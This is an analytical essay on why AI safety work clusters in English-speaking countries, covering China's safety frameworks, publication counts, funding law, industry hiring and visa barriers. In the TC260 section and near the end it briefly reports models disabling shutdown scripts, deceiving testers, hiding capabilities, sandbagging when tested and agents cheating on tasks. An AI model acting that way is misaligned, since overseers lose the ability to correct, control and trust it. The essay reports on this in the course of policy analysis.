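AI can translate between languages, and researchers increasingly use it to write papers. *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) examined more than two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024. The estimated share of AI-generated sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries, and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking ones. The increase was 10.2 percentage points in China and 3.5 in the Netherlands. Scientists whose use grew more also tended to publish slightly more, and the productivity gap between the two groups of countries was smaller among heavy users.

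Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found larger effects in 2.1 million preprints. They compared authors whose abstracts began to show signs of AI writing with similar authors whose abstracts didn't. In the repository for mathematics, physics and computer science, output rose by 43.0% among adopters with Asian names at Asian institutions and by 23.7% among adopters with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. If AI caused both increases and everyone in the two groups adopted it, the first group would gain on the second by about 16%:

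1.430 ÷ 1.237 ≈ 1.16

That gain is useful but small compared with the gap in safety papers. The estimate may also be too high, since people may take up AI when they are about to publish more anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to show cause and effect, and they left the core AI fields out of this analysis because those were growing so fast. The gain may be larger now, though, because their data stop in June 2024 and the models have improved a great deal since then.

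Not all research finds that the gap is closing. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) cites earlier research in which publications increased but native English speakers kept their lead in output.

Style is changing more clearly. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) tracks 5.6 million papers by authors from non-English-speaking countries and finds that those written with AI are closer to American English than the rest. The link between AI use and American style is strongest for teams based entirely in countries whose languages are furthest from English. The unfamiliar phrasing that readers once mistook for imprecise thought is disappearing from papers, and presumably from grant applications too.

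AI writing tools may help outsiders less than they seem to. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in papers written without AI, but a lower chance in papers written with it. They worry that because good prose has become a poor guide to good research, editors will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. Employers and grant-makers in AI safety could easily do the same, since a foundation with 500 fluent applications has more reason than before to ask which applicants somebody knows.

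Kusumegi and colleagues also hypothesize that AI could provide some of the informal knowledge that scientists otherwise pick up from well-connected colleagues. A student in Jakarta can already ask a model what forum jargon means, which of two research agendas looks more promising and how to answer a hostile reviewer, but she will still need a former colleague to vouch for her when she applies for a job in Berkeley.

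## Do political limits in China keep researchers away?

Money and language affect researchers in many countries, but researchers in China also face the Chinese state and American suspicion of it. People who say that politics keeps Chinese researchers out of AI safety may mean that AI risk is a forbidden subject, that nobody can set up an independent organisation to work on it, or that governments restrict contact between Chinese and foreign researchers. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a professor at Tsinghua might publish freely on models that deceive their users and still find it very hard to accept a grant from Berkeley.

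### Is AI risk a forbidden subject?

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published a framework for AI safety every year since 2024. It works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 at the opening of a national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

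Each edition has been broader than the last. In a television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that version 1.0 focused on flaws in the technology and dangers in its use. Version 2.0 added wider effects on jobs and ethics, and version 3.0 pays more attention to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses loss of control quite directly and includes preventing it in one of its five governing principles. It lists risks such as models taking system permissions without authorisation, deceiving the people testing them, hiding what they can do or refusing instructions. A separate box describes reports that some models disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and that others deliberately did worse once they recognised a test. The preface raises the possibility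 that self-improving AI will develop beyond what humans can foresee or control. Safety researchers in Berkeley and London study the same problems.

The framework isn't law, though Wen expects regulators to use it as a standard. It also makes promoting innovation the first priority, so companies needn't read it as an instruction to slow down.

China also has a rough equivalent of a national AI safety institute. Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The Association describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports. Its Chinese name puts development first and translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

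That July the Association hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The head of a state-affiliated think tank warned there about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. The Association also reissued voluntary safety commitments that Chinese companies had first signed in December 2024, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes.

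At the same conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, DigiChina's collection of comments by specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that Xi had used the Chinese term for "loss of control" (失控) and called this his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. In January, Xi had given a similar warning about future technologies in general.

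A subject that China's president raises in a televised speech is clearly not taboo, but it may still be a low priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape human control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority for governance, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. A young researcher choosing a topic might reasonably conclude that loss of control is safe to study but unlikely to attract much state money.

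### How many papers are there?

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation behind those newsletters, also counts Chinese papers on frontier safety. The averages for 2023 and early 2024 come from its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The two later figures are single-month counts from the July 2026 edition, as reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

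| Period | Chinese frontier safety papers per month |
|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | nearly 15 |
| June 2025 | about 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode by Nathan Labenz, gives a similar figure of 50 to 60 papers a month for mid-2026, taken from Concordia's online database. It starts from "a couple" of papers a month in 2023, which is lower than Concordia's average for most of that year. Measured from the average, output has grown by a factor of

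57 ÷ 6 = 9.5

in under three years.

Concordia's 2024 report includes a paper or preprint if Chinese authors contributed substantially to it and it concerns large models or AI for scientific research. The report excludes safety work on smaller models, as well as work on military weapons and on the security of AI systems themselves, such as protecting a model's files from thieves. Inclusion doesn't strictly depend on working in China, since one of the report's 11 key research groups belonged to ByteDance, whose relevant researchers were in the United States.

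This count is much narrower than ETO's. Fifteen papers a month is 180 a year, while ETO counted 6,772 Chinese safety papers over six years, or about 1,130 a year. On those figures, frontier work made up less than a sixth of Chinese safety research in early 2024. China's representation ratio of about 0.5 therefore mostly reflects work on robustness, explainability and similar subjects, and the ratio for frontier safety could be higher or lower. Labenz guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred frontier papers a month. China's output would be slightly above their combined total if that total is 50, and about a fifth of it if it is 300.

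Some of the growth may come from the rule about large models. In 2023 a Chinese group working on robustness might have used a small image classifier, which wouldn't count. By 2026 the same group could well be running the same kind of attack on a large language model, and its papers would count even if its staff and concerns hadn't changed. Safety papers have also multiplied at the big machine-learning conferences since 2020, so rapid growth isn't unique to China.

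Concordia has an interest in these numbers. It runs a safety forum at the World AI Conference and a platform that scores models for risk, as its newsletter's *AI Safety in China* archive shows, and it has briefed Google DeepMind and several Western think tanks. This work is more valuable if Chinese safety research looks substantial. But Concordia publishes its list of papers, so sceptics can check them. In 2024 it also tightened its criteria for calling a group important, which cut its list from 13 to 11; the 2026 report lists 28.

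Even a fairly generous correction would leave dozens of papers a month on a supposedly forbidden subject. Official encouragement probably didn't start the growth, because monthly output had more than doubled by early 2024, before the first version of the framework and a year before the Association. But in November 2023 China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for research on frontier AI safety, and ChatGPT had just made the subject more prominent, so we can't tell from the timing how much effect politics had.

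India and Japan provide a better test because they don't have China's political system. Their ratios in ETO's broad count are 0.4 and 0.5, about the same as China's. It seems more likely that something other than Chinese politics accounts for much of the low share of safety in Asian AI research than that each country happens to have a different obstacle of about the same size.

### Does "control" mean political control?

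Sceptics of the official record argue that the Chinese government has always wanted to control information technology, and that when it says AI must remain under human control, it may mean under the Communist Party's control.

A good deal of evidence supports this reading. The Chinese word for safety (安全) also means security. The regulator that guides the framework also polices what people may publish online. One of the risks listed in the framework is that attackers will get a model to produce "illegal information", which in China can include political criticism. Arcesati points out that "controllable", a standard word in Chinese AI policy, has referred at different times to political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology.

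The police are also involved in setting AI safety standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a state working group on these standards first met in March 2026. One of its vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. At that meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise one another's test results.

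Labenz thinks the sceptical reading is incomplete rather than wrong, and the text of the framework supports him. Censorship doesn't explain the interest in a model that disables its own shutdown script or deliberately underperforms on a test. Those are problems for anyone who wants a model to follow instructions, including a government that wants it to censor. Xi's speech is also more technical than political control requires. Labenz quotes a translation by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, which has a passage on how quickly "safeguards against loss of control must improve".

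Writing in DigiChina, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests why China now engages more with AI safety. When Chinese models lagged well behind, officials thought the dangers of the most advanced models were distant and regulated applications instead. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, engaging with safety helps China present itself as a credible leader to foreign governments and customers. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow.

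Arcesati is more doubtful that China's leaders mean the same thing by human control as safety researchers do. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested a broader idea, in which people keep their judgement and power in a world full of AI. That concern is serious, but it differs from the worry that a superintelligent system will pursue its own goals.

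Official motives matter less than official permission in determining who can do safety research. A doctoral student in Shanghai who wants to study deceptive models can now cite a speech by Xi and a national framework in a research proposal, whatever the purpose of either text. The student would have much less official backing for arguing that China should stop training larger models. In September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

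Donald Trump, like Beijing, opposed a slowdown, but an American group can campaign against the president's policy and raise money to do it. Chinese researchers would presumably be far more careful about opposing government policy, and this could easily leave China with technical safety research but hardly any advocacy. That matters for membership of the network because nearly half the posts in the 2025 headcount were in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work.

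### What would self-censorship look like?

Self-censorship is hard to detect in publication records, because researchers who avoid a topic they consider too risky look the same as researchers who were never interested in it.

Researchers occasionally self-censor in public. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, wrote a blog post about living with AI systems that surpass people. Liu suggested that society might end up close to communism, with much better living standards for everyone, and then broke off, writing, "let's stop here; I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise". The post went viral, and Zhang (2026) translates it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

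The sensitive subject seems to have been communism rather than AI's future. Liu went on to write quite freely that AI would soon match or exceed the work he had spent years perfecting, and that competition left him no choice but to join a "cruel arms race". One engineer's joke can't show where the limits are, but it suggests they have more to do with politics than with AI.

Political limits in China may leave gaps in research on subjects such as state surveillance, the army's use of AI, or whether the Communist Party itself can be trusted with very powerful systems. Concordia's count can't reveal a gap in military research because it excludes autonomous weapons. According to Labenz, a Chinese professor who has published widely on AI safety called *AI 2027*, an American scenario about the race to build superintelligence, "too political".

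A lack of published Chinese research on a topic doesn't prove that researchers are afraid to study it. In 2024, Concordia found little Chinese research on interpretability, which is hardly a politically sensitive subject. It explained that much of this work used models too small to be included in the database.

A better test would follow researchers who move. If people who leave Beijing for Singapore start publishing on surveillance or military AI within a year or two, while similar colleagues who stay don't, self-censorship becomes much more plausible. New employers and funders would also influence what they study, so the comparison would need researchers who moved between similar jobs.

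### Why are there so few independent organisations?

The American AI safety field grew largely out of small non-profits. A few people with an unpopular idea could find one rich supporter and work on it for a decade, roughly as Yudkowsky's institute did. Labenz argues that China has no such non-profit sector and that professors do the equivalent work there.

Chinese law is part of what keeps researchers away. Since 2017, a foreign non-profit has had to register a representative office to operate in mainland China, or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. According to EconoTimes, an organisation that does neither can't run or finance activities in China. Money for a temporary activity must pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner must account for it separately.

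The law makes foreign money harder to obtain, especially for people outside established institutions. A foundation in San Francisco that wants to pay for a summer school on AI control in Beijing can approach a university, file the summer school as a temporary activity and send the money to the university's account. This takes time and a willing administrator. But the foundation has no obvious way to give $50,000 to three recent graduates who plan to work from a flat, a kind of grant that is common in Berkeley.

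A 2023 amendment to China's Charity Law added that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. This doesn't forbid AI safety charities, but their founders and donors would have to be comfortable with the condition.

Foreign money might not have transformed the Chinese field even without these rules. Coefficient Giving made about $400 million of AI safety grants in 2025. If 1.9% went outside the English-speaking countries, as in the sample of its grants, the total for all those countries was

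$400 million × 0.019 ≈ $7.6 million

A third of that would be about $2.5 million for China, a large sum for the independent groups that now exist there but not enough to pay for anything like the American non-profit sector. This calculation may slightly understate the effect of the law, which could be one reason the 1.9% is so low. But American donors also gave very little to Germany and Japan, where no similar law stops them.

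China has plenty of charitable money. Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and the research firm Yishan Data estimate that Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023. About 14.6 billion yuan ($2 billion) went to scientific research. Nobody has published how much of that research money went to AI safety. If it were one yuan in a thousand, Chinese safety researchers would receive about $2 million a year.

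Companies gave more than three quarters of the 151 billion yuan. Those that depend on regulators' goodwill seem unlikely to fund a small, eccentric group with no official backing, although no survey of donors tests this inference. In an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Corvino thinks the rules and funding patterns both favour established institutions, and that commercial safety firms can do only what customers will pay for.

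Twenty of the 28 key research groups in Concordia's 2026 report are at universities. Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed institute, co-authored about a tenth of the papers. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes the lab's main purpose as supporting the Chinese AI industry, though it also builds safety tests such as SALAD-Bench, which includes questions about biological weapons, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation.

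Universities offer researchers salaries, students, computers and a good reason to publish. But professors have to satisfy their departments and win promotion, and theoretical work such as agent foundations might take ten years to produce anything a committee would recognise. A non-profit with one patient donor can wait that long.

China produces 12% of safety papers but has 4% of the posts in the headcount. The concentration of its researchers in universities could explain much of this gap, because the headcount can easily miss safety researchers in a computer science department with forty other projects.

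However, the headcount also leaves out German universities, and Germany has no comparable restrictions on foreign charities. Japan has a community of AI safety volunteers but hardly any jobs in the field. A shortage of specialised non-profits seems to be normal outside the United States and Britain, so Chinese law can't be the only reason China has one.

Independent AI safety groups do exist in China. In November 2026, *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026), a post on LessWrong, introduced a group that calls itself one of the largest AI safety communities in the country. The group teaches courses, often to employees of AI companies, and wants to start checking the training environments that Chinese companies buy from outside suppliers. It asks Western researchers for partnerships, donations or a conversation. Its members have evidently been able to organise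 under their own names and advertise on an American forum. They complain that safety expertise and resources are hard to get in China, particularly for AI companies while they are training models.

Concordia, also based in Beijing, publishes criticism of Chinese models in Chinese and English. Labenz treats this as evidence that the subject is open to discussion. The lack of a non-profit sector is therefore not a ban on independent work, but it leaves few organizations that could pay people to do it.

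### A safety hub inside Tsinghua

In July 2026 Tsinghua University's College of AI opened a safety hub modelled partly on non-profit centres in Berkeley and London. At the launch, which Labenz attended, speakers repeatedly said they wanted to match Constellation, a shared office for safety researchers in Berkeley, and the London Initiative for Safe AI. They also mentioned the Singapore AI Safety Hub, and had counted about 16 such hubs worldwide. The Tsinghua hub plans to send Chinese students abroad and invite foreign researchers to stay in Beijing, and its founding board includes a European professor who is moving there.

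The speakers credited American and British groups, including METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, as inspiration for the research they presented. They had plainly read a lot of work from the English-speaking network and wanted to be part of it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese researchers stay away because they find the network's concerns foreign or dangerous.

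Labenz found no coverage of the launch in English. He contrasts this with a large Chinese technology company that uses an AI agent to read American discussions of AI safety and write a daily report on them. If that is typical, Chinese researchers know far more about the Western network than its members know about them, and they seem absent partly because those members haven't looked. His account is based on one trip and mostly anonymous sources, but he paid his own way, and there is also an announcement of the launch in Chinese.

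The hub works around the lack of a non-profit sector by placing a network-style organisation inside a university. It will have the university's legal standing and will also be as cautious as the university. Useful measures in a year or two would be how many residents have come from abroad and how many graduates have found full-time safety jobs in any country.

### Who restricts contact with foreign researchers?

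Chinese officials have attended every global AI safety summit since Bletchley Park in November 2023. The invitation to Bletchley met some fierce opposition, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, but a vice-minister came with a delegation of academics and signed the declaration. Its signatories promised to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety".

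The first international network of AI safety institutes, which met in San Francisco a year later, left China out. Its members were the United States and governments on good terms with it. China had no institute at the time, and the Association appeared only in February 2025, but the lack of an institute can't be the full reason, because France was a founding member before it had one. The exclusion kept Chinese government testers out of joint exercises, but it had little direct effect on professors in China who wanted to write papers with researchers abroad.

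American rules on visas and research affect individual researchers more than China's political limits do. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from getting student or exchange visas if they had ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military research. Between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated academics who hadn't disclosed Chinese funding or appointments, which made American professors with federal grants more cautious about joint projects with Chinese institutions.

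These measures apply to AI research in general, so they shouldn't lower China's representation ratio in safety. A student who can't get a visa to study deceptive models would also be refused one to study image recognition. The measures may even raise the number of safety researchers working in China, because some who would have moved to California stay at home. They probably affect network membership most, because someone who can't spend a summer in Berkeley misses the meetings through which organisations there hire.

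China's own law on foreign non-profits restricts joint programmes as well as grants, so a fellowship run from London needs a Chinese partner before it can operate in Beijing. By late October 2026 China also had new export controls on AI, though Concordia's analysts wrote that they wouldn't end the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download. In his July speech, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", presumably with American restrictions in mind.

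China is also building an international AI network separate from those centered on Berkeley and London. Xi announced 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for people from developing countries over five years. The World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, began work in 2026. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China describes it in DigiChina's collection as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. These efforts are not mainly about safety, but a researcher in Jakarta may eventually find it easier to get to Shanghai than to San Francisco.

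Relations between the US and Chinese governments remain cool, and Brookings sees the divide widening (*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Shortly before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Palmer argued in *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety* (2026) that Trump and Xi had fundamentally different ideas about AI and how to regulate it. They did agree to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything down.

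Scientists have kept talking despite the political limits. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading researchers from China and the West five times since October 2023, in Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. American and Chinese experts have also written a shared glossary of AI terms in national security, last updated in January 2026. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* calls the glossary a modest contribution that can survive political disruption because both governments have a use for it.

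Researchers from Tsinghua also helped write the Singapore Consensus, the research agenda from the 2025 meeting in Singapore. A member of Concordia's staff is in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even though Clare and colleagues list a British government institute as its secretariat. In July 2026 the Association held a *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) in Shanghai, with Tsinghua as a co-host.

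Most of these exchanges are for senior people. In 2024, Concordia counted eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, only two of which focused on frontier safety. At a three-day meeting in Venice, a famous professor can agree on a statement about dangerous models and make useful contacts. A doctoral student in Hangzhou isn't invited, and she needs several months in a laboratory abroad, a supervisor who will recommend her to an employer, and a visa.

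## Do industry jobs draw researchers away from safety, or away from home?

Even with a visa and a recommendation, that student may never work on safety, because AI companies offer her more for other work. Tencent has recently offered some of ByteDance's data specialists up to three times their previous pay, according to KrASIA's *After Seed and Flow ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*. Capability teams also usually get more computing power, and helping release a famous model probably does more for a young researcher's career than showing that the model deceives its testers.

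High pay draws researchers to capability work at least as strongly in California, where companies pay some of the highest salaries in the world, so it can't explain why Beijing has fewer safety researchers than San Francisco. The explanation must involve a difference in the kinds of jobs available in the two cities. If 8% of research jobs at San Francisco's companies were in safety and only 4% at Beijing's, equally ambitious graduates would end up in safety half as often in Beijing, even with identical salaries.

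Industry can also draw researchers away from home while they stay in safety, and most counts then list them as American or British.

### Safety papers at the big companies

Companies rarely say how many safety researchers they employ, so the best substitute for a headcount is the number of safety papers they publish. ETO credits Google with 363 safety papers for 2019 to 2024, more than any other company. Tencent ranks fifth with 162, the most of any Chinese company. Big companies publish more of everything, so the table also gives each company's total number of AI papers.

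| Company | Country | Safety papers | All AI papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | United States | 241 | 2,673 | 9.0% |
| Google | United States | 363 | 4,575 | 7.9% |
| Amazon | United States | 194 | 2,456 | 7.9% |
| Microsoft | United States | 326 | 4,641 | 7.0% |
| Tencent | China | 162 | 3,410 | 4.8% |
| Alibaba | China | 125 | 3,663 | 3.4% |

Safety makes up 7.8% of the four American companies' papers and 4.1% of the two Chinese companies' papers. The two sets of totals may come from different updates of ETO's data, but a gap this wide would probably remain if they came from the same one. The industry explanation depends on a difference of this kind.

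It is too small to explain much of China's shortage, though. Tencent and Alibaba devote nearly three times as large a share of their research to safety as China does as a whole (1.5%), so they raise the national figure. Suppose they had matched the American companies' 7.8%. Their safety papers would have risen from 287 to

7,073 × 0.0784 ≈ 554

and the extra 267 would have added about 4% to China's total. Taking all six companies out of the count barely changes the gap between the two countries.

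The gap between the companies also depends on counting safety papers and all AI papers over the same years. ETO's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* gives much larger totals for AI papers, such as 11,213 for Google's parent company and 4,915 for Tencent. With those totals, the safety share is about 3% for each of Google, Microsoft, IBM, Tencent and Alibaba. But the tracker apparently includes many older papers, most of them American, from years when hardly anyone wrote about safety, so the table is the fairer comparison.

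Companies might do more damage by hiring people out of universities before they write any safety papers. This would lower China's representation ratio only if safety researchers left universities more often than other AI researchers, or if Chinese companies were more likely than American ones to move them to other work. The second is plausible given the table, but measuring it would require following individual researchers' careers.

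The paper count also gives little weight to Anthropic and OpenAI, which probably matter most. Neither is among ETO's top ten companies, so each has fewer than 76 papers. But Labenz argues in Cognitive Revolution's episode on China that these two account for most of the reported American lead over Chinese companies in safeguards.

Grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also don't divide neatly by country. Anthropic received the highest grade. The three companies that failed were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France, with Mistral last. The grades measure companies' practices, not the size of their safety staff, and even a good grade is relative. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened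 or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger levels.

The best industry safety jobs seem to be at a few companies in San Francisco and London. An American graduate in Ohio has to move to take one, as a foreign graduate does, but doesn't need a visa to work in San Francisco.

### Promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and managing severe risks from their models. Four more companies joined later. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) names the original signatories. METR tracks which companies have published frameworks, and the table is based on its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as of December 2025.

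| Company's home | Signed | Published a framework | Had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| Canada | 1 | 1 (Cohere) | – |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 (Naver) | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 (G42) | Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | 3 | 0 | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| France | 1 | 0 | Mistral |

Ten of the 12 companies from English-speaking countries had published a framework, compared with two of the eight from elsewhere. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on a device such as a phone. Company size may explain some of the gap, because several of the companies that published nothing are start-ups with few people to spare, though Magic, a small American start-up, did publish one.

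A company also doesn't need a large safety team to write a safety framework, because the framework can commit it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed all twelve frameworks and found their commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54%, three times the current median, which implies a median of about 18%.

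The three Chinese companies' failure to publish is weaker evidence about safety work in China than it seems. Labenz's best guess is that Chinese companies see setting standards as the government's job and would feel they were overstepping by publishing their own. They have been willing to make commitments at home. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments that closely resemble the ones from Seoul.

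People disagree about whether the companies kept those promises. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from a second round in 2025. A reader replied that the second round was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and others had already disclosed how they were carrying out the first. According to Labenz, five of ten Chinese developers publish safety evaluations of their models.

State institutes in China also do some of the testing that companies' own teams do in San Francisco. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, invites companies to register for its safety assessments. CAICT extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in February 2026, Concordia AI reported. Shanghai AI Lab published a risk framework with Concordia in 2025, and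 also tested models with software from the British government's institute. A young researcher in Shanghai who wants to test models for dangerous abilities may therefore find a job at an institute sooner than at a company.

Besides Naver and Samsung, the South Korean technology and telecoms companies Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and LG AI Research signed a separate pledge in Seoul to work with safety institutes, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development"*. Yet no South Korean organisation appears in the 2025 headcount of safety staff, either because the companies' promises created few jobs or because the compiler couldn't see those jobs.

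No company from Japan, India or Germany signed the commitments in Seoul. This fits the industry explanation for Japan and India, where graduates can't join a domestic company that has publicly committed to managing severe risks. The explanation fits Germany less well, since its representation ratio in ETO's broad count is 1.3.

### Ten jobs at ByteDance

In October 2026 ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, announced an Alignment & Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers for it. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, called it the first standalone safety and alignment department at a Chinese frontier lab. 杨 (2026) writes in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* that Chinese model developers had mostly handled this work within company-wide compliance. Compliance staff rarely publish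 papers or apply for fellowships in Berkeley, so earlier counts may have missed some of them.

A new department at ByteDance's Seed will work on the safety of AI agents and on preventing models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to an internal email quoted in Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). It will also train models to stay within their authorisation and bring in outside evaluators. Seed promises the team computing power comparable to what its frontier-model teams get, which would remove one of the usual reasons researchers prefer capability work. It is unclear from the announcement whether the pay will also be comparable.

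The department will be larger than ten people, because ByteDance's existing Responsible AI team and part of its Chat team are moving into it. The ten new posts alone would add more than a fifth to the 45 that the headcount found at Chinese organisations. ByteDance had formed another department with "safety" in its name that August, but TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes its work as mainly sourcing, generating and cleaning training data. KrASIA puts that department at about 1,000 people.

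Not all ten will be in China. Seed is recruiting in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. It was already hiring for other work in San Jose in February, The Star reported in *ByteDance building out artificial intelligence team in US* (2026).

Seed gives a commercial reason for the department, arguing that safety and alignment now determine whether a company can deploy its models at scale. If that is right, other companies will have the same reason to hire, whatever they think about loss of control. Other Chinese companies show signs of this. Between September and late October 2026, Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's measures against agents that cheat on their tasks, a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, and Kimi's limits on cyberattack abilities.

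### Foreigners in American and British jobs

Aigerim, the hypothetical researcher from Almaty, holds one of the British posts in the headcount. How many of her colleagues also come from abroad?

Nobody seems to have published the nationalities of people who work in AI safety, but there are figures for two related groups. Among effective altruists surveyed in 2024, 34.1% of those living in Britain and 12.4% of those living in the United States came from another country. The MATS programme in Berkeley reports that roughly 50% of its fellows are international. It had trained 446 people by early 2026 and says about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, so its intake is a fairly good guide to who has joined the field recently.

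These two figures allow a rough estimate. The headcount found about 1,100 posts, of which about 550 were at American organisations and 275 at British ones. If safety staff were as likely to come from abroad as effective altruists, the number of foreigners in those posts would be

550 × 0.124 + 275 × 0.341 ≈ 162

If half the people in American and British safety jobs came from abroad, as at MATS, that would be about 410 foreigners. All other countries combined had only about 275 safety jobs. So the foreigners working in safety in these two countries may well outnumber the safety jobs everywhere else.

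Counting people by origin would therefore reduce the concentration considerably. American and British organisations have 75% of the world's posts, but people working for them in their home country would fill only 38% to 60%. The United States and Britain produce about 18% of AI papers, so even 38% is about twice the share one would expect from the size of their AI research.

On these numbers, migration accounts for between a quarter and two thirds of the excess, and probably closer to a quarter. The 18% also counts researchers by where they work, and many AI researchers in America come from abroad, so a benchmark based on origin would be lower. Moves between English-speaking countries, such as from Canada to the US, don't make the field any less English-speaking.

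The MATS figure has that last problem too. Ryan Kidd, who now runs the programme, moved to it from Queensland, and an applicant with his background would presumably count as international despite coming from an English-speaking country. MATS doesn't publish a breakdown by country. Its *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers gender and race, but race doesn't show which country someone comes from, since a Korean American from Los Angeles would be in the same group as a researcher from Seoul.

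The survey of effective altruists gives a way to guess. Of the respondents who lived outside the United States, about 34% lived in Britain, Canada or Australia. If MATS's international fellows were similar, the share of all fellows from outside the English-speaking countries would be

0.50 × (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.33

A third would be a much larger share than the location of safety jobs suggests. This figure is only a guess, because people who apply to MATS in Berkeley may differ from people who answer a survey about effective altruism. MATS could quickly calculate the actual share.

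### Who can get to Berkeley?

MATS's summer 2027 programme offers fellows a $19,200 stipend, free housing and paid travel. Someone from Jakarta could attend without savings, but she would still need permission to enter the country.

For summer 2025, MATS told applicants from abroad that citizens of countries in the US visa waiver programme could apply online, expect an answer within three days, and stay for up to 90 days, enough for the ten-week programme. Everyone else needed a B-1 visa, which allows a longer stay but can take much longer to get, depending on the country. Applications closed on 18 April and the programme began on 16 June, which left 59 days for MATS to choose its fellows and for the fellows to get their visas.

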